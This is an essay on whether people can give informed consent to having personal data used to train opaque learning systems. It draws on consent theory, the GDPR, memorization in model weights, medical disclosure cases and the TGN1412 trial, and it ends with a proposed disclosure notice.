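# Can anyone give informed consent to processing by opaque learning systems?

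## What informed consent requires and where a learning system keeps data

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, after being told what she is permitting and understanding enough of it. The idea developed in medicine and medical research, where doctors and investigators need a person's agreement before they intervene in her body, and lawmakers later extended it to personal data. It is difficult to apply to machine learning systems because the provider (the company that trains the system or offers it to the public) often doesn't know which training data the system may later repeat, and so cannot tell the person whose consent it seeks. Whether anyone can give informed consent without that information depends on what consent requires and on what happens to data inside the system.

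### What consent does and what it takes

Consent changes what other people may do. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, describes it as a power to create rights for others simply by deciding to. Hurd writes that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party" and an invasion of privacy into an intimate moment (quoted in Woodard, *Bad Sex and Consent*). The privacy example also applies to data. A colleague who reads a private letter with permission performs the same physical act as one who reads it secretly. Woodard disagrees with Hurd and argues that some acts wrong a person even though she consented to them. If so, valid consent to data processing would not settle whether the processing was harmless.

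The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as agreeing to what another person does to you under a particular description of the act. A patient who agrees to a blood test for anaemia has not agreed to an HIV test on the same sample. When someone agrees to help "improve the model", it is unclear whether that description covers a model that can reproduce her words to strangers.

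Bioethicists usually break informed consent into elements. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose list appears in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, count seven: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, recommendation, understanding, decision and authorization. Recommendation applies to clinical care, and decision and authorization are nearly the same when a person clicks a button, which leaves five elements that matter for data.

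Competence is the ability to understand and decide. Most adults who use a chatbot have it, and someone else usually has to decide for those who lack it.

Disclosure is harder to define, since nobody can disclose every fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for what a doctor must mention: what professionals in the field conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her own values. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the professional standard. The reasonable-person standard requires disclosure of material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable person in the position of the person consenting would want to know about before deciding. The chance that a chatbot will repeat a medical secret looks like a material risk, but a provider cannot tell users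 how large that risk is, because it does not know.

Disclosing information to people does not ensure that they understand it. Many clinical trial volunteers, for example, do not understand that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial aims to produce scientific knowledge rather than to help them recover. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, consent is valid only if the person is competent, acts voluntarily, and understands what she is authorizing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. A clear notice that nobody reads would meet only this weaker requirement.

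Voluntariness excludes coercion, which works by threats, and undue influence, which works by excessive or improper rewards. Authorization means that the person gives permission rather than just putting up with what happens. People disagree about whether silence counts as authorization. Some hospitals test all incoming patients for HIV unless they object, and defenders of such policies call this "presumed consent". Critics call it a fiction, because a patient who says nothing may never have considered the matter. The same dispute arises over any privacy setting that a company switches on by default.

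### From Nuremberg to data protection law

For most of its history, medicine did not require informed consent. *Decorum*, an ancient Greek treatise traditionally attributed to Hippocrates, advised doctors to conceal most things from the patient. That changed with *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, which emerged from the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. It made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and required enough knowledge and comprehension for "an understanding and enlightened decision". Before accepting consent, the experimenter had to explain the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and method, along with "all inconveniences and hazards reasonably to be expected". The last phrase limits the duty to foreseeable hazards. Nobody knows an experiment's results in advance, so a rule that demanded complete foresight would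 have ended research.

In 1974 the United States set up a national commission on research with human subjects, which issued the Belmont Report in 1979. The report, which the US health department (HHS) publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It acknowledges that "controversy prevails over the nature and possibility of an informed consent". It finds the reasonable-patient standard too weak for research, since a volunteer takes on risks she has no medical need to take. It suggests a "reasonable volunteer" standard instead, under which a person receives enough information to decide while knowing that the procedure is neither necessary for her care "nor perhaps fully understood". The report also says that investigators should never withhold information about risks to win cooperation, and should answer direct questions truthfully.

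The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a similar vocabulary to personal data. Article 4(11), reproduced in *GDPR* on the website Deceptive Patterns, defines consent as any "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject, the person the data is about, must signal agreement "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action".

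Data law nevertheless gives consent a smaller role than medical ethics does. Article 6 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) permits processing on any one of six legal bases: the data subject's consent, a contract with her, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest or under official authority, and the legitimate interests of the company or a third party where her interests and rights do not override them. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, notes in *Conditions for Valid Consent* that the law does not rank these bases and that nobody should treat consent as the default choice. A company that processes data without consent may therefore have another legal basis for doing so, whereas a surgeon who operates without consent has usually committed a wrong, except in emergencies.

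Companies that train AI often rely on legitimate interests, though lawyers have disputed whether they may. EU governments want to settle the point, and on 21 October 2026 they agreed on a position for negotiating changes to the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their text would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027.

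### Training and weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, predicts what text comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, an enormous set of numbers. Before training, the weights encode nothing useful and the predictions are random. Training software has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The software repeats this over a vast amount of material. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, puts its datasets at trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words, and the equivalent units of images and sound). The figure comes from its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a notice that state law requires.

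A chatbot's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, and every user's conversation runs on the same weights. What users type can change them later if the provider includes saved conversations in further training. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, as its *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains.

A trained model can contain some of its training data through memorization, the encoding of a particular piece of data in the weights so that the model gives it unusually high probability. If a model assigns high enough probability to each successive word of a sentence, it can output the whole sentence without storing it in a file. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that models "do not store or retain copies" of what they learned from and that training merely adjusts their parameters. That is accurate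 if a copy means a file that somebody could open, but it leaves out memorization. Ted explains in *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, that memorization happens by default in all but the simplest models and that nobody can predict which items a model will memorize, or how many. OpenAI concedes, in a technology explainer that calls its models "learning machines, not databases", that they may occasionally repeat widely quoted content. How often models repeat private content has to be measured.

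### Logs, memory and weights

Retention, the keeping of data in any form, can therefore happen in quite different places within one service.

Logs are the stored records of what users typed and what the system answered. They are text in ordinary databases, so the provider can search them for a name, count the matches and delete them. Users can inspect some of these records themselves. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a saved chat history, an export function for personal accounts, and temporary chats that stay out of the history but which the company may keep for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Users cannot see the provider's other copies, which may include a training dataset built from many people's conversations. That dataset is also a collection of files, and the company's staff can search it just as easily.

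A memory feature carries facts from one conversation into later ones so that the chatbot can tailor its answers. It typically stores them as readable notes or summaries, which someone with access can read and correct. Software chooses what to keep, however, and the notes may include inferences the user never typed. How much of the memory she can see depends on the interface. In ChatGPT, the memory controls are separate from the training controls, so turning off memory does not keep a user's conversations out of the training data for future models.

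The weights are much harder to inspect. Each training example shifts a great many weights slightly, and each weight is shaped by countless examples, so no particular group of weights corresponds to a given letter or person. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to look up a name. Testing has to be indirect, either by prompting the model in many ways to see whether it produces the text or by measuring the probability the model assigns to it. A positive result proves that the model memorized the text, but a negative one may only mean that the tester tried the wrong prompts. *Loose-Lipped Large Language Models Spill Your Secrets* (Winograd, 2023) describes these models as inscrutable to "both their architects and the data subjects". A system is opaque when a person cannot find out what it does, or might do, with data, and this opacity is hardest to overcome in the weights.

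### A letter about a sister's diagnosis

Suppose a woman receives a letter from her sister, who has just been diagnosed with a serious illness. The letter includes the sister's name and diagnosis. The woman pastes it into a chatbot and asks for help writing a kind reply. Her account has a setting called something like "improve the model" turned on. On personal ChatGPT accounts, the equivalent setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default.

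The letter goes into the logs immediately. The memory feature may record that the user has a sister with this illness. Because the setting is on, the provider may also add the conversation to a training dataset, and training on it can leave a trace of the letter in a later model's weights.

The provider could tell her a good deal about this, and much of it is already on OpenAI's help pages. She could learn that her chats may train future models and how to opt out, that opting out covers only new conversations and deletes nothing from her history, and that if she later clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the company may still train on that entire conversation. In *Consumer privacy*, OpenAI promises to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible", and OpenAI (2025) describes a filter that detects and masks names, phone numbers and similar details. According to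 the California notice, some training data may still include personal information. A filter that masked the sister's name might well leave the illness, the town and the names of her children, which could be enough for a neighbour to recognise her.

A company with ordinary records can establish other facts, including whether it selected this conversation for training, what the filter removed, and which models it then trained on the result. Neither of OpenAI's help pages on training gives users this information about their own chats, or an error rate for the filtering. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on openness, gave OpenAI zero in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* for disclosing how the company acquired training data for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had named only broad categories, including information that users provide.

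The provider also does not know beforehand whether a future model will memorize the diagnosis, which prompt would make the model output it, or whether a stranger will ever type that prompt. The output might come through extraction, where somebody tries to make the model reveal memorized data, or through regurgitation, where the model reproduces the text in ordinary use without anyone looking for it. A longer privacy notice could disclose what the provider knows about its records, but it could only state that these other facts are unknown.

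The woman is the user, but the diagnosis is her sister's, and under Article 6 consent has to come from the data subject. The woman can permit the use of her own words, but she cannot waive her sister's claims. Nobody has told the sister anything, and she has no account in which to change a setting.

### What "can" means in the question

"Can anyone give informed consent?" is ambiguous, and people who disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions.

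One of them is conceptual, and no survey of users could answer it. Suppose the woman reads a perfect notice, understands every line and deliberately leaves the setting on. Does she give informed consent, although neither she nor the provider knows whether the letter will resurface? The answer depends on what disclosure and understanding require when no one can know part of the truth.

Whether people give informed consent in practice is an empirical question. Actual users may click through the notice in a few seconds or never learn that the setting exists. If most users are like that, informed consent could be possible but rare, and better design might help. Design could not help if informed consent were conceptually impossible.

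Whether consent is legally valid depends on the statute and the authorities that apply it. The GDPR defines consent as requiring a clear affirmative action by the user, and a switch that the company turned on is hard to describe that way. But this matters only if the company relies on consent as its legal basis. If it relies on legitimate interests, a court could find the training lawful without deciding whether the woman, let alone her sister, had consented.

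## The view that consent is impossible when nobody can know what the system may reveal

On one view, the woman with her sister's letter cannot give informed consent even after reading a perfect notice, because no notice could contain what she most needs to know. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that people cannot give informed consent to the use of data when they cannot know what the data may reveal, and that with large bodies of data even experts cannot know this. If he is right, clearer notices and more honest companies would not make informed consent possible.

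### Three kinds of opacity

Müller treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person, so a system can be opaque to a customer but clear to the company that runs it. He calls this shallow opacity. For example, a bank refuses a credit card application and tells the applicant only that "the system has decided", though the bank could find out the reasons if it wanted to. The woman faces shallow opacity when she wonders whether the provider selected her conversation for training, since the provider's records contain the answer.

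A system with standard opacity, the usual "black box", is opaque even to experts. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, was trained to win, but nobody told it which moves were good. Its programmers wrote the learning procedure but cannot explain the patterns it produced.

According to Müller, no expert can remove deep opacity, which is the uncertainty about what data might reveal in the future. His main example is anonymized data. The owner of a dataset deletes the names and wants to know whether anyone could still identify the people in it. A person's nationality usually reveals little, but if only one person in the file is Icelandic, that entry may be enough to identify her and expose the rest of her record. Owners have often misjudged this risk. Winograd recounts that researchers re-identified some Netflix subscribers after the company released anonymized data for a contest.

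An analyst can establish what a particular method extracts from a dataset, but not what future methods will extract from it or what it will reveal when combined with other data. Hospitals monitor premature babies' heart activity and blood oxygen, mainly to trigger alarms, and used to discard almost all the readings. When researchers analysed the full stream, they found patterns that appeared before any symptoms of potentially fatal conditions. Winograd describes a model that accurately predicted patients' race from medical images, even degraded ones, although human experts could not. According to *All Our Data Will Be Health Data One Day*, data people gave up in the past will become increasingly relevant to health.

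This reasoning also applies to systems without neural networks. A spreadsheet can be deeply opaque, and so can the provider's log of the woman's conversation, even though staff can search the log for every word of the letter. Training adds standard opacity to this deep opacity.

### The argument step by step

Müller makes the argument about consent in a few sentences. Set out in full, it runs like this:

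1. A person gives informed consent to a use of data only if she knows at least the main implications of consenting.
2. The main implications include what the data, or a system trained on it, may reveal.
3. What it may reveal depends on future methods and on other data that someone may combine with it.
4. Nobody can know in advance what those methods and data will be.
5. So nobody can know what the data or the system may reveal.
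6. So nobody can know the main implications of consenting.
7. So nobody can give informed consent to the use.

Müller states the first premise but not the second. The second is plausible, at least for a letter about an illness, since most people would want to know above all who might read it. He is inconsistent about whether the conclusion is universal, as it must be to make consent impossible. His abstract says that people "often" cannot make the judgments that privacy requires, while the body of the paper says that big data analytics "always" has the deeper kind of opacity.

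The argument is persuasive largely because neither the provider nor the person asked to consent knows what the system may reveal. A doctor who seeks consent usually knows more than the patient and can narrow the gap through disclosure. A provider that does not know what its model will reveal cannot do this, and more diligence would not solve the problem. *Aspects of Data Ethics in a Changing World* says the promise of big data lies in applications that are "unknown (indeed, unknowable)" at the outset, so companies keep data partly because they do not yet know how it will be useful.

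### Later uses that no notice can list

Winograd reaches a similar conclusion from American privacy law, which relies mainly on "notice and choice", where a company says what it will do with data and people opt in or out. She imagines an "AI Lab" that obtains explicit consent from every user before training a language model, then licenses the model to other companies, which train it further for their own purposes. The lab cannot tell its users what those purposes are, because it does not know who its clients will be and because the model may turn out to have abilities that nobody predicted. A user who would happily contribute to a music recommender might refuse to contribute to a weapon. Winograd adds that even specialists only partly understand the risk of memorization, so users have to decide whether to accept a risk that nobody can measure for them.

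The user who objects to the weapon would object even if the model never repeated a word she wrote. She needs to know what the data will be used for, whereas Müller's argument is about what it may reveal. Winograd also doesn't go as far as Müller. She thinks choice cannot protect privacy by itself, but she would keep it, and she points out that more than 80 percent of iPhone users refused tracking once Apple asked them plainly.

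Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi (2021), in *AI, big data, and the future of consent*, call the same difficulty the problem of re-purposed data. Someone lets her phone share its location to see the local weather. She probably does not imagine that her data could end up in a file like the one reporters obtained in the United States, which held more than 50 billion location records from over 12 million phones. Someone else lets her friends see what she "likes" on Facebook, and a third party uses the likes to predict her sexual orientation or her politics. Companies may also be unable to foresee how they or others will later use data. Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi also object that people who reject a company's terms often have to give up the service. That is a good reason to doubt that their consent is voluntary, but it would apply even if everybody knew everything about the system.

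Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) say in *Can AI be Consentful?* that informed consent "becomes impossible" with generative AI. Their example is a voice actor who records speech for a system that will narrate audiobooks. The trained model could also imitate him giving financial advice, endorsing a politician or spreading hatred, and nobody could list in advance everything it might make his voice say.

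These examples mix two problems. One arises when a client decides to put the lab's model to military use. People consent to an act under a particular description, so the old permission doesn't cover the new use, and the company can stop and ask again. Andreotta and colleagues themselves conclude that if a new use brings new risks, people should learn of them and agree before it goes ahead. The original consent may still have been valid for what it covered.

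Nobody decides that a model will regurgitate its training data. If the sister's diagnosis leaves a trace in the weights, a stranger's innocent question may bring it out, and the provider would have no natural occasion to go back and ask permission. Only the original permission can cover that risk. The impossibility argument is therefore stronger when applied to accidental disclosure than to new purposes, although new purposes get more attention in the literature.

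### Training opacity and inference opacity

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity and training opacity. A network has inference opacity when experts cannot tell, by inspecting it, why a given input leads to a given output. It has training opacity when they cannot tell how its weights resulted from its training data. A network can have training opacity without inference opacity. For example, anyone could follow a network with only two weights from input to output by hand, and still be unable to tell which of a million training examples had moved those weights to their present values.

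Inference opacity matters most to someone like the rejected credit card applicant, who wants to know the reason for an output. The woman deciding about the letter has more reason to worry about training opacity. As Hatherley and colleagues explain, training is so sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples, that in practice nobody can predict the finished model from its training set. The provider therefore cannot work out beforehand how this letter will change the weights.

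But she only needs some idea of the chance that a stranger will see the diagnosis, and that can be estimated without knowing how her letter would change the weights. Hatherley and colleagues similarly argue that information about a black box's reliability can help a doctor justify accepting or overriding its advice, even when nobody has explained how it works. Training opacity rules out an exact forecast for one letter, but a useful estimate may still be possible, depending on how well testing works.

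### Does the argument rule out nearly all consent?

Müller grants that people "hardly ever know the full implications of their actions". He suspects that such knowledge is impossible, because nobody can tell in advance which facts will be relevant. If informed consent required such knowledge, nobody could give informed consent to an operation or to a friend reading their diary. His first premise avoids this result because it requires people to know only the main implications.

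The same difficulty arises at step 6. Premises 3 and 4 show that nobody can know *everything* the data may reveal, but Müller needs the stronger claim that nobody can know the *most important* things it may reveal. He gives no separate argument for that claim. What remains undiscovered might be trivial or very unlikely to come out.

He makes the same slip with a list of questions that he thinks data protection obliges someone to answer, such as "Does this data include information about me?" He says that nobody could justify answers to them, even with perfect expert knowledge. Yet if the sister asked that question about the provider's log, the answer would be yes, and a simple search would justify it. Nobody could justify the further claim that the log reveals nothing else about her. Deep opacity deprives people of a guarantee that the list of implications is complete, which is a real loss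 but a smaller one than having no justified answers at all.

A defender could reply that with personal data, the surprises often matter most. Pistilli and Trevelin retell the story of the American retailer Target, which worked out that some of its customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. No shopper would have expected cotton balls to reveal a pregnancy. A father complained about the baby advertisements his teenage daughter was receiving, and later found out that she was pregnant.

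The story is alarming but a poor example of something unknowable, because Target built the algorithm to find pregnant customers and could have told them so in one sentence of a notice. Its shoppers therefore faced shallow opacity. The same is true of the location records, since the companies that passed them to data brokers knew they were doing so. Much of the evidence for the impossibility view shows companies failing to say what they know, which better disclosure could fix. The premature babies' readings are a better example of a discovery that nobody foresaw, and that discovery saved lives.

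Andreotta and colleagues are pessimistic about current practice, but they do not accept such a demanding standard. They write that requiring people to fully understand an algorithm's workings before they can consent would "set the bar unnecessarily high". A heart patient can consent to surgery without knowing how the heart functions, provided that she knows the health risks and how the operation may affect her life. In *Automated informed consent*, Andreotta and Lundgren (2024) propose software that people could delegate their consent decisions to, a proposal that would make little sense if nobody could consent to such uses at all.

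### Ignorance with limits and without

The best reply to Müller starts from an everyday case that Andreotta and colleagues give in a footnote. Someone who gets into a car knows that it might crash and injure her, and that the chance is usually small, but not whether it will happen on this trip. If she learns that the driver is drunk, she should think again. Her ignorance is limited, because she knows what kind of harm to expect, how bad it could get, and very roughly how likely it is. By contrast, a person who signs a promise to pay whatever sum a stranger later names may understand perfectly well that she doesn't know the sum, but few people would call her informed.

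Deep opacity means that people who permit the use of data are always ignorant of something, but their ignorance may still be limited. If limited ignorance is compatible with informed consent, then deep opacity does not show that such consent is impossible.

One of Müller's own examples supports this reply. To show that moral judgment depends on what a person knows, he cites the runner Oscar Pistorius, who shot his girlfriend through a closed toilet door and said he had mistaken her for a burglar. Pistorius was first convicted of culpable homicide, and later of murder on the ground that he had meant to kill whoever was inside. The murder verdict did not require him to know who that was. Guilt and consent are different, so the comparison offers only limited support, but in both cases a person can know enough about what she is doing without knowing every detail.

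A model cannot repeat more of the woman's letter than the letter contained, though its output may mix in false details. At worst, strangers read the whole letter. If she had pasted in a cake recipe, she could accept that outcome without knowing how likely it was. Because the letter contains a diagnosis, the worst case is unacceptable, so her decision depends on how likely it is, and a provider that cannot give even a rough figure has told her too little. Somebody might also infer more than the letter says, since a future method, applied to the letter together with other records, might uncover facts about the family that neither sister knows.

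The voice actor is better placed to give informed consent than Pistilli and Trevelin suggest. Though he can't know every recording the model might produce, he can understand the danger that it may be able to make his voice say anything. But he lacks control over who uses his voice and for what. The American actors' union has negotiated agreements with two AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out and have some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin think it unclear how much protection this gives.

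Limits of this sort can also apply to purposes. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* holds that patients can validly consent to "a wide range of more or less specified future uses" of their data. This claim depends largely on the uses being "more or less specified", since a patient who consented to a range that excluded nothing would be in the same position as the signer of the open promise.

### What would have to be true of learning systems

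For step 6 to follow, the things nobody can foresee would have to include a material risk that nobody could confine. Testing would have to fail to show how often models repeat material from the records they learn from, and technical limits on what a model takes from any one record would also have to fail. The ignorance would have to be permanent too. If a provider could run a test but has not, its users may well be uninformed today, but the provider's negligence does not make informed consent impossible.

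Müller doubts that the problem is beyond remedy. He points to differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change a result. He concludes that avoiding deep opacity would take massive changes in data science, in particular giving up identifiable data altogether, but that "this is not impossible". The opacity that he says nobody can remove therefore comes from a way of working with data that providers could change, though not without sacrifice.

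His argument comes closest to succeeding when a provider trains a model on sensitive letters without such limits and then publishes the weights. Nobody can take back the copies, and anyone who keeps one can try new methods on it for decades. A provider that runs the model only on its own servers can filter the answers, restrict suspicious queries and eventually delete the weights, so that methods invented later have no model to work on.

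## The view that consent to an acknowledged unknown is still consent

Doctors routinely ask patients to consent to treatments with unpredictable results, and courts and ethicists usually treat that consent as valid. By the same reasoning, the woman with her sister's letter could give informed consent to training even though nobody knows what the model will repeat, as long as the company tells her what it knows and admits what it does not know. This is less than Müller asks for, because the woman would need to know the limits of the company's knowledge but not everything beyond them.

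### What courts require doctors to disclose

American law on disclosure owes much to *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury, who was nineteen, had severe pain between his shoulder blades. His neurosurgeon, William Spence, suspected a ruptured disc and operated on his spine in February 1959. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that about one percent of such operations lead to paralysis, but he thought it bad practice to tell patients because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

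The D.C. Circuit rejected medical custom as the standard for disclosure and held that doctors must disclose the risks that are material to a reasonable patient. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability might be material, and the court left a jury to decide whether a one percent chance was material in this case. But it declined to require "full" disclosure, which it considered unrealistic, and said judges should assess a doctor's silence by "foresight, not hindsight".

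The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her baby had about a 9 or 10 percent chance of getting its shoulders stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her. The obstetrician's policy was not to mention this risk, because she believed that women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby suffered serious injuries that a caesarean would have prevented. The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives, and that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages".

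They also borrowed a refinement from an Australian case in which a surgeon did not warn a woman, already blind in one eye, of a risk to the other. A risk is material if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would care about it, even if most patients would not. This could matter for the letter, because a provider whose software detects names and phone numbers in conversations has some reason to know that this user has more at stake than someone asking for a recipe.

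The Supreme Court criticized an older approach under which a duty to inform a patient could arise only because she asked questions. Patients who know least are the least able to ask, so those who most need the information don't get it. The same criticism applies to a provider that explains memorization only on a help page that users have to look for.

Neither case requires doctors to disclose what nobody knows. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the judges no longer let the medical profession decide which risks to discuss, but they left it to medical experts to establish what the risks are. In a later English case, *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust*, a woman had a hysterectomy in March 2008. The surgeons performed it competently, but nerve damage left her with chronic pain, and she sued because nobody had warned her. *Consent, causation and Chester* (Cashman, 2018)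 explains that the Court of Appeal applied the *Montgomery* test in two steps. A judge first asks which risks the doctor knew of or should have known of, and only then whether those risks were material. According to University Hospital Southampton's *Aspects of disclosure*, a reasonable gynaecologist in 2008 would not have known that this operation could cause chronic pain through nerve injury. There was therefore no duty to disclose the risk, and she lost.

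These decisions help an honest provider, within limits. The words "should have known" mean that ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have learned more. A company that never tested its model for memorization, although its competitors routinely do, would have a weak defence. The cases are also about negligence, and a court can excuse a doctor's silence without finding that the patient was well informed, as in *Duce*, where the woman knew nothing about the risk of nerve pain.

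Her doctors, moreover, did not know there was anything to disclose. A provider, however, may know that models memorize some of their training data and that it cannot say which data. A reasonable person with her sister's diagnosis would probably attach significance to that. Applied consistently, the materiality test would therefore require such a provider to disclose that it does not know which data are memorized, although neither court had to decide such a case.

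### Treatments and diagnoses that nobody can explain

Doctors also accept a good deal of ignorance about why treatments work. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. Writers who think explainability is unnecessary cite lithium, the painkiller acetaminophen and the diabetes drug metformin, which doctors prescribe without fully knowing how they act. Surgeons also perform gastric bypasses without fully knowing how they work. If patients can consent to these treatments, informed consent cannot require anyone to understand the mechanism.

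Blackman and Veerapen compare diagnoses made with the help of opaque systems to other diagnoses that nobody can fully explain. Doctors call a condition idiopathic when they know of no cause for it, and they reach some other diagnoses only by ruling out the alternatives. Patients consent to treatment based on these diagnoses, and Blackman and Veerapen argue that using an opaque system creates no greater obstacle to consent. They suspect a double standard, since they found no one in the literature worrying about consent after an idiopathic diagnosis.

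One critic replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which factors she weighed. Another points out that drug trial results carry over to new settings better than test results for learning systems. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable.

Applying the comparison to the woman's letter raises a bigger difficulty. Lithium's mechanism is obscure, but doctors have given it to a great many people and can tell a new patient which side effects to expect. The provider's engineers know in outline how training leads a model to memorize text, but they can't tell the woman whether a letter like hers will resurface. Established drugs show that a person can consent to something without knowing how it works. Whether the woman can consent without knowing what the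 processing might do to her is a harder question, and volunteers face a similar one when they take a drug that no one has taken before.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that TeGenero, a small German company, hoped would treat rheumatoid arthritis and a form of leukaemia. It activated T cells, which direct much of the immune response, without the second signal they normally need. In rodents it seemed to favour the T cells that restrain the immune system. Monkeys given large doses showed no signs of illness.

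The contract research company Parexel ran the first human trial in a unit it rented at Northwick Park Hospital in London. According to the teaching case *Ethical Considerations in Phase I studies*, volunteers would receive £2,000 for a three-day stay and about a dozen later visits. The first group was eight healthy men. Two would get a placebo, and the other six would get 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of the highest dose in the animal experiments. The British medicines regulator and a research ethics committee both approved the plan.

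The fullest account of what the men were told is the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The information sheet warned that the study "may involve risks that are currently unforeseen". It said that animals had shown no significant side effects, and that animal results were not a precise guide to the effects in humans. It also mentioned anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and compared the danger to eating peanuts or shellfish in a restaurant. The Alliance for Human Research Protection's *Calling for impartial investigation* (2006) reproduces the passage on anaphylaxis.

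On 13 March 2006, staff gave the first infusion at 8 a.m. and began another every ten minutes. The earliest symptom, headache, began no sooner than 50 minutes after an infusion, so the first man could not have reported one before 8:50. By then four men had received the drug and the fifth was due. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that within 90 minutes of infusion, all six men given the drug were having a violent inflammatory reaction, a "cytokine storm", in which the immune system floods the body with signalling molecules. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, but the NZ Herald reported that one lost his toes and some of his fingers.

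The regulator found that the manufacturers had made the drug properly and that Parexel had followed the approved plan. According to The Scientist's *Letters*, the regulator concluded that the most likely cause was an unpredicted biological action of the drug in humans. If these were all the relevant facts, the trial would be a pure case of consent to an acknowledged unknown, because the sheet mentioned unforeseen risks and one occurred.

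But TeGenero had warned in its brochure for investigators that the drug might cause a cytokine storm, because an older antibody had caused one. It wrote that "appropriate counter-measures must be taken" without explaining what these were. An immunologist writing on TeGenero's letterhead told the ethics committee that the risk was low but that nobody could completely exclude it. The first version of the information sheet, from December 2005, mentioned cytokine release. The ethics committee found the sheet too technical and asked for a simpler one. The final version, from February 2006, no longer contained the term. The Royal Statistical Society also notes that the sheet did not explain what could go wrong if the drug failed to single out the restraining T cells in humans. As far as the working party knew, nobody had told the men that six of the eight would receive the drug.

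Ethicists severely criticized the form at the time. The Canadian physician and research ethicist Michael Goodyear said that it failed to convey how uncertain a first-in-human trial is and that the risks "were well known", according to BioEdge's *Consent form for drug trial disaster flawed, say critics*. A longer version of the article, *Consent form for drug trial disaster flawed*, adds that volunteers who left early without giving a reason could lose their payment. Greg Koski, a former head of the US office for the protection of research subjects, called this "very coercive language". The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objected most that the form left out the odds of getting the drug, because he thought a volunteer should be able to hear that his chance is 75 percent and decline.

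The men's consent was therefore defective because the sheet gave a general warning about the unknown instead of a specific warning about something the company knew, not because the trial was uncertain. The sheet could have said that a related antibody had caused a dangerous immune reaction, that the company thought this unlikely with TGN1412 but could not rule it out, and that three out of four volunteers would get the drug. A man who understood this and took part would have had a fair idea of the gamble, although neither he nor TeGenero knew how it would turn out. The Royal Statistical Society recommended a better standard, "open protocol, hidden allocation", under which volunteers learn everything about the design of a trial except who will get the drug.

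### A notice for the letter

A provider that applied this standard to the woman's letter might show her the following notice when she pastes it in, with the training setting off until she answers:

On this view, a person can consent to training with unknown effects if the request says what is unknown. For example, a company might ask to train future models on a conversation in which a user is getting help replying to a letter about their sister's health. The request would say that the user can refuse and still get help, and that the company will keep a copy of the letter if they agree. It would explain that software will try to remove names and phone numbers but will miss some, and will leave in details such as an illness or a town, which may be enough for someone to recognise the sister. It would also say that models sometimes repeat training passages to other people, that the company recovered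 N out of every million passages it tried when testing its last model, and that other methods might recover more. The company would admit that it does not know whether a future model will repeat the letter, what question would bring it out, or who would be asking. At worst, strangers could read the whole letter and work out whom it is about, and the company might never find out or be able to remove the letter from the model. Because the user cannot give permission for their sister, the request would ask them to refuse unless she has agreed.

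N stands for a result from the provider's own tests. A provider without one would have to write "we have not measured this", and most people with a diagnosis at stake would then have good reason to refuse. The notice is short because doctors do not meet their duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely collecting signatures, as the judges said in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*.

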